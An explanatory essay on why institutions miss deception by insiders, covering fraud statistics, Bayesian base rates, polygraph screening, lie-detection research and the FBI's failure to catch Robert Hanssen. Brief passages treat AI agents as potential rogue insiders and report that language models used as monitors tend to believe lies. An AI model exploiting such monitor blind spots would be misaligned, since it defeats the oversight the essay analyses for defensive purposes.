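# Why institutions miss deception by their own people and AI models

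## What insider deception is and the steps by which it is caught

Insider deception is the deception of an institution by someone it has let in and trusts, such as an accountant who forges invoices, an intelligence officer who works for another country, or a technician who damages a machine and then signs its inspection sheet. It often goes undiscovered for a long time. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud had run for 12 months before anyone discovered it, and one in twenty had run for more than five years.

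### Insiders, monitors and deception

An insider is a person or AI system to which an institution has given legitimate access and some trust. Official definitions differ slightly. The US National Insider Threat Task Force, as quoted in *Insider Threat Mitigation*, counts "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources". *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also covers harm that an insider does through an understanding of the organisation. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University, include people who used to have access, so a dismissed administrator whose old password still works is an insider too. Google DeepMind has recently begun to treat AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) as potential rogue insiders, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to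 protect itself* (2026).

A monitor is any person, unit or program whose task is to notice misconduct by insiders, such as an internal auditor, a counterintelligence squad or software that scans payments. Most monitors are insiders themselves, with the same opportunities for misconduct as everyone else and sometimes better ones. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014), cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

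Deception includes more than lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. People can also deceive by staying silent or by saying something true. A purchasing manager can deceive by keeping quiet while a colleague misreads a contract, or by truthfully telling an auditor that a supplier delivered every order in March when the forged invoices date from April. Deception, as traditionally defined, must also succeed in giving someone a false belief. That would exclude a forged receipt that an auditor sees through, so a more useful definition for studying institutions is conduct meant to make others believe something false, whether or not it works.

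Some of what people call insider deception involves no deception, because the culprit does nothing to hide the misconduct. Investigators found no concealment in 11% of the cases that ACFE collected, and in 39% the culprit had created false paper documents. When an institution misses an unconcealed theft, it is probably because nobody was checking.

An engineer who reports a wrong reading that she believes has made an honest error, which misleads her employer but isn't deception. The usual statistics mix the two. The repository of over 3,000 incidents behind the work of Gardner and colleagues includes unintentional ones, so a count of "insider threats" can't be used as a count of liars. Error and deception are also hard to tell apart in practice. Rex Booth, the security chief of SailPoint, points out in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*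 that an action under valid credentials may come from malice, a mistake, or a stranger who has taken over the account.

Another failure is organisational self-deception, in which a group avoids or dismisses evidence that its members could have used but would rather not have. This can happen without anyone lying. Bunn and Sagan describe organisations, including intelligence agencies and many nuclear operators, that regard their staff as a screened elite and stress loyalty so often that managers come to assume insider problems only happen elsewhere. A single case can involve a culprit who lies, a clerk who makes an honest mistake in the culprit's favour, and a director who prefers not to ask. Distinguishing these failures is still useful because they have different remedies. Better questioning might expose the liar, for example, but it doesn't fix an account that nobody reconciles.

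### Why an insider is harder to catch than an outsider

An outsider has to get in first, which tends to leave evidence such as a broken lock or a login from a strange address, but an insider already has access. An accountant who forges an invoice opens the same files at the same hours as one who doesn't. Because an employee's presence isn't suspicious the way a stranger's is, a monitor has to work out the purpose of ordinary acts.

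Insiders also know the checks. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation monitors on the way to its vault, one more sensitive than the other. On Thursdays, the building next door processed medical isotopes, and the emissions set off the more sensitive monitor, so staff turned it off. Any employee planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. Robert Hanssen spied on and off from November 1979 to February 2001 while working for the FBI, and he could search the bureau's database for his name, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

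Most insiders have a clean record, but it is weak evidence that they are honest. In the ACFE cases, 88% of the culprits had no known fraud charge or conviction, and 85% had no known punishment or dismissal for fraud at work. Even if no honest employee had ever been charged with fraud, a clean criminal record would be only 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as common among honest employees as among fraudsters, so finding one should raise the odds that someone is honest by about 14% at most. The true figure is lower, since a few honest people have been charged. Screening may still have kept some fraudsters from being hired, but it does little to identify the fraudsters who were hired.

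Finally, colleagues vouch for people they like. Bunn and Sagan warn of the "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. Trust and access both tend to grow with rank, and frauds by higher-ranking people last longer. In the ACFE data, the median duration is 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Trust probably explains only part of this difference, because senior managers also commit more than their share of financial statement fraud, which takes a median of 24 months to surface, and can often override the controls that would stop a clerk.

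An institution does, however, have far more information about its own people than about strangers. It holds their expense claims and emails, and their colleagues see them every day. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds that ACFE collected, and more than half of those tips came from employees. In 84% of cases the culprit had shown at least one behavioural red flag, most often living beyond their means. That last figure calls for caution because investigators reported the red flags when they already knew who was guilty, and the survey has no matching figure for honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles or a bad temper.

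### Six steps to a catch

For an institution to catch an insider, a series of things has to go right:

1. The act leaves a trace, which might be a log entry, a gap in the stock or a colleague's memory.
2. The trace survives.
3. Someone looks at it.
4. That person finds it suspicious.
5. The suspicion reaches somebody with the power to act.
6. The inquiry settles on the right suspect.

Bunn and Sagan describe failures throughout this chain. Security seals are meant to reveal tampering, yet a study of 120 types found that every one could be defeated without detection by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store. In 2009 the US Army kept its detailed files on officers only at the local level and destroyed them when an officer moved on, so the next unit never saw them. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a new detection system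 produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and by 2012, when three protesters got through four fences, the guards had apparently tired of checking. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall but took it for construction work, so they failed to interpret the trace correctly rather than failing to notice it.

People who suspect a colleague may also fail to report it. A labourer who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report such talk, but apparently none did. Choosing the right suspect can be difficult too. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland after seizing the families of two managers and forcing the managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted.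 Even when investigators correctly identify a culprit, they may miss accomplices, because 49% of the frauds in the ACFE data involved two or more people.

If each of the six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and roughly three in four deceptions go uncaught. For the chain to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. If just one step works 20% of the time and the other five work 80% of the time, the chain works less than 7% of the time.

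Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because they tend to fail together. An executive may be able to keep an act out of the books, limit who sees the books, and supervise whoever receives the complaint. Suppose half of all deceivers are easy cases, for whom every step works 95% of the time, and half are hard cases, for whom every step works 65% of the time. The average step still works 80% of the time, but the chain now catches 74% of the easy cases and 8% of the hard ones. That is about 41% overall, compared with 26% under independence. About nine in ten of those caught are easy cases, so an institution that studies only the people it has caught will overestimate how well its checks work.

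Suppose an employee submits one false invoice a month. If the chain had an independent 26% chance of catching each invoice, the employee would survive a whole year less than 3% of the time. That doesn't fit well with a median fraud of 12 months, although the comparison is rough because not every fraud works by monthly instalments. The chance per act is probably much lower than 26%, and the gap that let the first invoice through probably lets the others through as well. For example, if nobody reconciled the account in January, it's unlikely that anybody will in February.

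### Measuring a check

The 26% in the example is a hit rate, the share of real deceivers that a check flags. A hit rate is of little use alone, because the same check also runs on honest people. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are deceiving it. The base rate, the share of deceivers in the group before any evidence about an individual, is 0.1%. A check that flags 8 of the 10 has a hit rate of 80%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,990 honest employees, its false alarm rate, the share of honest people it flags, is about 1%.

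Institutions can usually learn their false alarm rate, because an inquiry into an honest employee leaves a file and often a complaint. The hit rate, the share of deceivers they catch, is much harder to learn, because a deceiver whom every check missed leaves nothing to count. For corporate fraud, a decent estimate took the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, after the Enron scandal. Its former clients suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, and frauds that had begun earlier came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares those clients with other companies. It estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The third is an upper bound, because even the closer scrutiny must have missed some frauds.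 The figures don't carry over directly to employees who deceive an employer, because these are frauds by companies, often against their own investors.

Time to detection, the interval between the start of the misconduct and the institution's discovery of it, has the same gap. A fraud that is never found has no time to detection, so the 12-month median covers only frauds that were caught, and how long the others last is unknown.

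Some of these failures have nothing to do with insiders. A weak seal or an ignored alarm helps a burglar as much as an employee, and the protesters at Y-12 were outsiders. But the destruction of the Army's files and the silence of the labourer's workmates both depended on the person being one of their own. Finding out which of the six steps fail more often for that reason means comparing the insider with a stranger who did the same thing and left the same trace.

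## Why believing colleagues is usually right and sometimes disastrous

Most people in most institutions aren't deceiving anyone, so a colleague's odd behavior usually has an innocent explanation. A payroll clerk who stays late three nights in a row probably has a backlog. Ignoring the late nights makes sense if deceivers are rare enough and inquiries are expensive enough, and a short calculation gives the threshold.

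### How strong the evidence has to be

The calculation starts from the base rate, written p. If one clerk in 1,000 is an embezzler, the odds that any given clerk is one are 1 to 999, or p to (1 − p). Evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is deceiving than if he or she is honest. This is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

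odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one clerk in 1,000 is an embezzler, that 20% of embezzlers never take a holiday for fear that a stand-in will find the false entries, and that 1% of honest clerks never take one. Never taking a holiday is then good evidence of embezzlement, because embezzlers are 20 times as likely as honest clerks to do it. But embezzlers are so rare that about 98% of the clerks who never take a holiday are honest.

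Whether 2% justifies an investigation depends on the cost of a miss (leaving a deceiver alone) and the cost of a false alarm (investigating an honest person). Investigating pays when the odds of guilt, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the condition is:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose missing a deceiver is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 people are deceivers, the evidence justifies an investigation when it is at least about 10 times likelier under guilt than under innocence (999/100), and the missing holidays are strong enough. If only 1 in 100,000 are deceivers, the evidence has to be about 1,000 times likelier, and the missing holidays are 50 times too weak. The formula applies only if an investigation always finds the truth. If it would expose only half of the deceivers,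 the evidence would have to be twice as strong.

The formula gives a misleading answer when p is wrong. Suppose the true rate in a department is 1 in 1,000, but the director thinks it is 1 in 100,000 because she hired these people and eats lunch with them. She receives a file on one of them containing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 200. The chance that this person is guilty is about 17% at the true rate, but only about 0.2% at the rate she believes. An investigation is worthwhile only above about 1%, so she closes the file. Her reasoning is correct given her estimate of the rate. The same reasoning would lead her to close any file with a likelihood ratio between 10 and 1,000, even though the true rate would justify an investigation. Few files contain stronger evidence than that unless someone has confessed or been caught in the act.

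She won't easily learn from experience that she is wrong. Because she closes the files, her department catches nobody, and a department with no known cases looks like one where deception is very rare.

Real estimates of p have this problem too. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a US scientific advisory body, compares the one major spy the FBI had caught with the perhaps 100,000 agents it had ever employed. The count of one depends on the word "major", since courts had also convicted two other agents, Richard Miller and Earl Pitts, of spying for Moscow. The council allowed for the possibility that major threats were ten times as common as press reports suggested, and still considered them very rare. But with the costs above, going from one spy in 100,000 to ten lowers the required likelihood ratio from 1,000 to 100.

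The base rate also depends on the kind of misconduct. The council thought careless disclosure of secrets, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. A manager who relies on one general impression of staff honesty will therefore tend to misjudge how common some kinds of misconduct are.

An institution can often do more about the cost of a false alarm than about p. Suspending someone is expensive, but comparing one expense claim with one hotel bill is cheap. If a quiet first look costs a ten-thousandth of what a miss costs, a likelihood ratio of 10 is enough to justify it even at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. (Several weaker signs can reach the same figure together, if someone combines them.)

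### A polygraph test for 10,000 employees

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if an agency gave the test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 90% of the time. The agency can choose how deceptive someone has to look to fail. The last two columns below follow from the council's counts.

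| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Spies among those who fail | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict about false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 8 | 4.9% | 51 |

If missing a spy is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a failed test needs a likelihood ratio of about 10 to justify an investigation at this base rate. On the sensitive setting, the ratio is only 5. Measured in units of one false alarm, that setting would prevent 800 units of harm by catching eight spies and cause 1,598 by putting loyal people under investigation. The strict setting would prevent 200 and cause 39, so it is worth using, but it misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the sensitive setting. The council declined to settle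 the matter with a cost-benefit calculation because, it said, nobody could put sound numbers on morale, careers and national security together. It did conclude that the test left the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, with an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many real threats.

The table also overstates how accurate the polygraph is likely to be in screening. The National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected screening to do worse. A laboratory examiner can ask about a particular mock theft, but a screening examiner has to ask something like whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Spies can also train themselves to alter their reactions. The table's exact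 counts come from a simple statistical model. The council warned against taking them literally but expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

Police can get much better results from the same test because they use it on suspects. The council calculated that if a test has an accuracy index of 0.80 and is set to catch half of the liars, 81% of those who fail are guilty when half of the suspects are guilty. When one person in 1,000 is guilty, the figure is 0.4%. A detective's good results with the polygraph are therefore a poor reason to use it on a whole workforce.

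Passing the test is even weaker evidence than failing it. On the strict setting, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, so a pass lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that passing "cleared" a person. After the Hanssen case, the FBI tested about 700 of its personnel, and its director said that fewer than 1% still had unresolved results. The council thought that three such tests over 15 years would probably not have caught Hanssen before he did considerable damage.

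Polygraph screening does a different kind of damage when too many people fail. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. The council accepted that screening may still deter some people and lead others to confess, but it found little research on when deterrence works.

### How well people recognise a lie

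Most suspicions at work start with someone's impression, and impressions are much weaker evidence than a polygraph. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

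People judged 47% of the lies to be lies, but also 39% of the truths, so the impression that someone is lying is only about 1.2 times as likely when the person is lying as when they are telling the truth. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that likelihood ratio raises the chance of deception to 1.2 in 1,000. An honest manner is about as uninformative. It raises the odds that a statement is true by 15 or 20%, about as little as a clean criminal record can.

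In most offices, a person who believes everyone will be right more often than one who tries to spot liars. If one statement in a hundred is a lie, the believer is right 99% of the time, while someone who judges statements as accurately as people do in laboratory studies is right about 61% of the time. But the believer misses every lie, and a single lie may cause almost all the harm.

The usual experiment hides how often believing colleagues is right, because it presents as many lies as truths. In Bond and DePaulo's collection, 343 of the 384 groups of judges faced an even mix. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, a 2025 reanalysis of the same collection, examines what that mix implies for the results. The headline figure of 54% accuracy describes conditions in which half of what people hear is false, which is not the case in ordinary workplaces.

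Professional experience doesn't seem to make people much better at detecting lies. In 19 studies that gave the same statements to ordinary people and to experts, including police officers, judges and auditors, the experts were no more accurate. Across the wider collection of studies, experts were a little more suspicious, which leads people to catch more lies but also to disbelieve more true statements.

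The cues people use to judge honesty may even protect some of the more dangerous insiders. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares 66 kinds of behaviour with people's judgments about who was lying. Seeming incompetent correlated strongly with being judged a liar (0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A capable, well-prepared colleague will probably seem honest whatever they are doing, and such people tend to get promoted to jobs with more access.

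### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues that people usually don't weigh the evidence before believing someone. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger it doesn't occur to them that a statement might be false.

The trigger for suspicion may be a known motive to lie, a shifty manner, a statement the listener knows to be false, or a warning from a third party. In an institution, all of these can easily fail to reach the people who need them. The manager who approves a purchasing officer's invoices may not know about the officer's gambling debts. The delivery records that contradict the invoices may be in another building, and the storekeeper who has noticed the empty shelves may report to someone else.

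In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that believing people by default is useful because checking every piece of incoming information would be an impossible burden. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them usually gives the right answer without any checking. At a low base rate, the investigation formula gives roughly the same result. But someone applying the formula would notice strong evidence and act on it, while someone who believes by default may read the same evidence and never ask whether it is evidence of anything.

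Telling people to be suspicious has a limited effect. In Levine's first deception experiment, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even participants made highly suspicious leaned towards believing. Levine says researchers have now tested and replicated all his theory's major claims, although he and his collaborators did much of that work.

On a rival account, people make an informed guess instead of believing by default. They know that a speaker's behaviour tells them little, so they rely on what they know about the situation, and they usually guess "honest" because honesty is common. The laboratory figures fit both accounts, since both predict that people will believe too many lies when half the statements are lies. But the two accounts imply different remedies. If people are making informed guesses, giving them an accurate base rate should make them more careful. If Levine is right,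 a memo about base rates may do little when nothing has prompted the reader to doubt a particular invoice. Laboratory experiments can't easily separate the two accounts, because asking someone "Is this a lie?" already suggests that it might be. For this reason, Bond and DePaulo suspect that their experiments, in which people judged about 56% of statements to be true, understate how much people believe in daily life.

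A language model that replaces a human listener may also tend to believe what it is told. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that models built to reason before answering were less inclined to believe statements than other models, but more inclined to than people. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 were good at recognising truths but bad at recognising lies. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may behave differently. The finding is still a reason to test an automated monitor on lies separately from truths, because a model that calls everything honest will score extremely well on ordinary office email, most of which is honest.

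### Knowing the person

People often feel that they could tell if a friend were lying. In 1986 McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that as two people become closer, each grows more confident of being able to read the other without getting better at it. In their account, this confidence makes each readier to believe the other, so they miss lies that a warier person might have questioned. Their study of dating couples supported this, since confidence rose as relationships became closer but accuracy did not.

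In one of the studies in *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, however, intimate partners were generally better than friends at detecting deception, and wives were better at judging their husbands than husbands were at judging their wives. People who know someone well can compare a statement with that person's usual behavior. For example, a wife who knows that her husband never volunteers details about his day may notice when he does.

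Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and speaker already knew each other, but they found that judges who had seen the speaker beforehand were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who hadn't. These judges also seemed more trusting. Taking part in the conversation seemed to have the same effect on trust. Participants judged 65% of the speaker's statements to be true, compared with 56% for outsiders judging someone else's conversation. Controlled experiments found no reliable difference in accuracy between participants and outsiders.

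Familiarity can thus make people better at telling lies from truths but also raise how much evidence they need before doubting. The second effect probably matters more for an institution. Even after a gain of four percentage points in accuracy, an impression has a likelihood ratio far below 10, while a manager who won't consider that a friend might be stealing can disregard a bank statement with a ratio of several hundred.

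Colleagues usually know each other better than strangers do but less well than spouses, and these studies don't measure them directly. People who have shared an office for ten years may know each other's habits very well without knowing anything about each other's debts. Most likely, they become good at noticing when a colleague is upset or distracted but remain bad at working out why.

### Looking for something that is almost never there

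Rarity affects what people see as well as what they believe. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, which suggests that some of those misses happened because they had got used to pressing "no" and did so before they could stop themselves. A study of medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

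The effect does seem to occur in skilled work, however. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the second session was an experiment. But they would presumably take more care with what they believed were real patients, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

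People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The spies in the polygraph example would belong to the rarer group.

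Telling people to look harder probably won't solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Planted targets worked better in the paper's own experiments. Rewards help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward for finding it.

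The effect may not be the same size for auditors checking ledgers as for radiologists reading scans, because the tasks differ. If anything, the auditor's task looks harder. A radiologist has seen many tumours and knows roughly what the next one will look like, while many auditors and security officers will never knowingly meet a serious insider case. Insiders can also study the methods used to catch them.

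If a similar effect occurs in offices, institutions may count rarity twice. Suppose an analyst finds access records with a likelihood ratio of 50. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the records justify an investigation. But the analyst has looked at such records for years without finding a spy, so he skims them and reports a minor irregularity, which sounds more like a ratio of 5. The supervisor rightly allows for the rarity of spies, but applies the formula to a ratio that the analyst had already lowered for the same reason, and closes the case.

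### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most laboratory lies are trivial, but Bond and DePaulo report that detection rates for high-stakes lies are still within a few points of 50%. Researchers have studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. High-stakes lies might seem easier to detect because an embezzler who may go to prison could show fear, while a student who pretends to have enjoyed a film has nothing to fear. Some tests do find much higher detection rates, but Bond and DePaulo attribute these mostly to chance in small tests.

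Their data on motivation are mixed. Experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed found that lies were slightly easier to detect when the speakers cared more. Comparisons between studies did not show this, but they did show that motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. An innocent employee questioned after a theft may therefore look dishonest, because someone afraid of losing a job also badly wants to be believed.

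A more serious limitation is that the experiments remove most of what catches liars outside the laboratory. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the judge had to decide on the spot. People who are asked how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Tips were also the most common way that frauds were discovered in the cases the ACFE collected. The 54% figure therefore can't predict how many insiders an institution will catch. It probably carries over quite well to judgments based only on a person's words and manner, so a manager who interviews a suspected employee and comes away convinced has learned very little.

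The experiments also assign people to lie, whereas insiders choose to. People who expect to be bad at lying, or who hate doing it, may never try to defraud an employer, so the insiders who try could be harder to detect than a random student. Insiders can also choose whom to deceive, and Bond and DePaulo point out that liars with that choice should go where their targets are most trusting.

This makes p depend on how closely the institution looks. Suppose a company has ten warehouses where storekeepers count every delivery and theft is very rare. Head office sees the low rate, decides that its people are honest, and stops the counting at the three sites whose managers it knows best. The calculation was right while the counting continued. But now a short delivery from a dishonest supplier or purchasing officer will go unnoticed at those three sites, and head office no longer has the counts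 that would show the rate rising.

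## How spy hunts left out the hunters' own agency

In 1985 and 1986, the CIA and the FBI lost nearly all their important sources on the Soviet Union. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, arrested them one after another, and at least ten were executed. Nothing on that scale had happened before. One obvious explanation was a mole, an employee of an intelligence or police service who secretly works for another country.

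Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI approached the KGB that October. They betrayed some of the same people. Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983, had betrayed a few others. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994. It then spent most of the next seven years searching the CIA for the remaining spy, and didn't arrest Hanssen until February 2001.

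### Robert Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. In November 1979, eight months after moving to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he offered his services to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He earned at least $21,000 and betrayed a long-serving FBI source inside the GRU. In the spring of 1981 his wife found him in the basement with a message from the Soviets, and he stopped spying.

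He started again in October 1985 with an anonymous letter to the KGB. Within two months he had named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were the FBI's best Soviet sources. Ames had already named both in June. Over the next six years Hanssen handed over thousands of pages, including US plans for nuclear war and an FBI study of possible Soviet moles. He stopped in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new mole hunt that he knew about. He spied for a third time from 1999 until his arrest. By then, according to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*, Moscow had paid him $600,000 in cash and diamonds and given him two Rolex watches.

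The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, which interviewed Hanssen at length for its 2003 report, concluded that he was not a master spy. He put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The Russians apparently thought this was an American trick and complained to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's computers, but it failed to identify him.

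At least one fellow FBI agent, his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, had suspected Hanssen by then. In August 1990 Wauck heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer, and he took this and other worries to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently. The inspector general believed that Wauck had said enough to warrant some follow-up, but the supervisor dismissed his concerns. No rule required the supervisor to pass them on, and no office in the FBI collected such reports.

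The strongest evidence was in the FBI's case database, introduced in 1995. Hanssen made thousands of searches in it that had nothing to do with his job. He looked up his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. An honest agent might search for his own name out of curiosity, but it's hard to think why he would also search for obscure places that Russian intelligence used. The system could show who had searched for what, but the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation, and it had taken up none against Hanssen.

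### The task force that found no evidence

Late in 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov. It assigned six agents to find out how the two had been exposed and whether an FBI mole was responsible. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) examines their work. The report covers the Ames case and was written while Hanssen was still at large.

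The agents began sensibly, by trying to list everyone in the FBI who had known about the two men. As many as 250 people at the Washington field office alone probably had, and document control was so poor that a complete list was impossible. So the agents gave up on examining individuals, and didn't check whether anyone with access had unreported Soviet contacts, a drinking problem or sudden money. Instead they looked for explanations outside the FBI, mainly at the CIA, about which they knew very little. In September 1987 they reported that they had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, but didn't mention that they had hardly looked for one.

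A search that finds nothing is evidence of innocence only to the extent that it would have caught someone guilty. This search would have found nothing whether or not the FBI had a mole, so the result had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should have left everyone about as worried as before.

The agents couldn't have put hundreds of colleagues under surveillance. But suppose 500 people across the FBI had known about the two sources, and there was an even chance that one of them was the leak. Each would then have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, perhaps a hundred times the rate for the FBI as a whole. That is still too low to justify a full investigation of each person, but high enough to justify a check as simple as looking at financial records, if the law allows it. The check would have had to go beyond Washington's 250 to include Hanssen, because he had learned the bureau's Soviet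 secrets at headquarters and was working in New York for most of the inquiry.

Later studies had much the same result. One team tried to resolve old allegations of moles in the FBI, working in date order. By late 1988 it had reached the 1960s, and the FBI abandoned the project the following summer. Another team examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had caused most of the significant failures, but the team suggested that a mole at the CIA was the more likely cause. In 1991 the two agencies set up a joint unit, and its final report in March 1993 listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. The unit acknowledged that the FBI might have a mole too, but it did not draw up a list of FBI employees.

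Even the 1997 review partly shared this blind spot. The inspector general reported that the six agents had done essentially no investigation of FBI personnel. But Ames's confession seemed to account for the loss of Motorin and Martynov, and none of the recommendations in the review's public summary was to check the people the task force had skipped. The summary criticised the FBI mostly for paying too little attention to the disaster at the CIA. That criticism was fair, since the review was about Ames, but his arrest had in effect hidden the evidence of another mole.

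### The wrong man

After arresting Ames, the FBI still had losses it couldn't explain, and reports of a mole even more damaging than he was. It decided early on that the mole worked for the CIA, and then settled on one officer. The inspector general's 2003 report doesn't name him, but he was Brian Kelley, a counterintelligence specialist who had worked on one of the cases the mole had betrayed. The inspector general thought Kelley was an understandable first choice.

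An extensive investigation of Kelley produced no conclusive evidence, yet the squad became convinced that he was guilty. Some of his behaviour was ambiguous, and the agents believed that an "objective and scientific process" had led them to him. They sent a man with a foreign accent to Kelley's door to warn him that he was in danger and offer him a way out of the country. Kelley reported the visit, as an innocent officer would, but remained the chief suspect. The CIA put him on leave in 1999.

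Investigators can remain sure of a suspect's guilt even after an investigation finds nothing. Suppose they start out 60% confident that a man is a spy, and believe that watching him and searching his home would expose a real spy 80% of the time. If they find nothing, their confidence should fall to about 23%. But suppose they tell themselves that a really good spy would leave nothing to find, and that their methods would expose such a man only 20% of the time. Then finding nothing lowers their confidence only to about 55%. After that, almost nothing the suspect does can clear him. In this case, the real mole had left something to find, since he was keeping his money in an account under his own name.

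The same reasoning applies to the choice of agency. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the mole is at the CIA and a 30% chance that he is at the FBI, and that a thorough search of the CIA would find him 80% of the time if he were there. If the search fails, the chance that he is at the FBI rises to 68%. Even if the investigators had given their own bureau only a 1% chance at the start, three independent failed searches of the CIA would raise it above half, but a starting chance of zero would stay at zero however many searches failed.

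The FBI never concluded that the Kelley investigation had failed, which is probably why it kept suspecting him and overlooking its own employees for so long. While the squad believed Kelley was the mole, it saw no reason to look inside the FBI, and because nobody looked there, no better suspect turned up. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau was reluctant to consider itself the source of a leak unless it had a lead to a specific FBI employee. The bureau believed the mole had betrayed FBI sources and operations, and it had information suggesting that he might be one of its own people, but it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee during the search.

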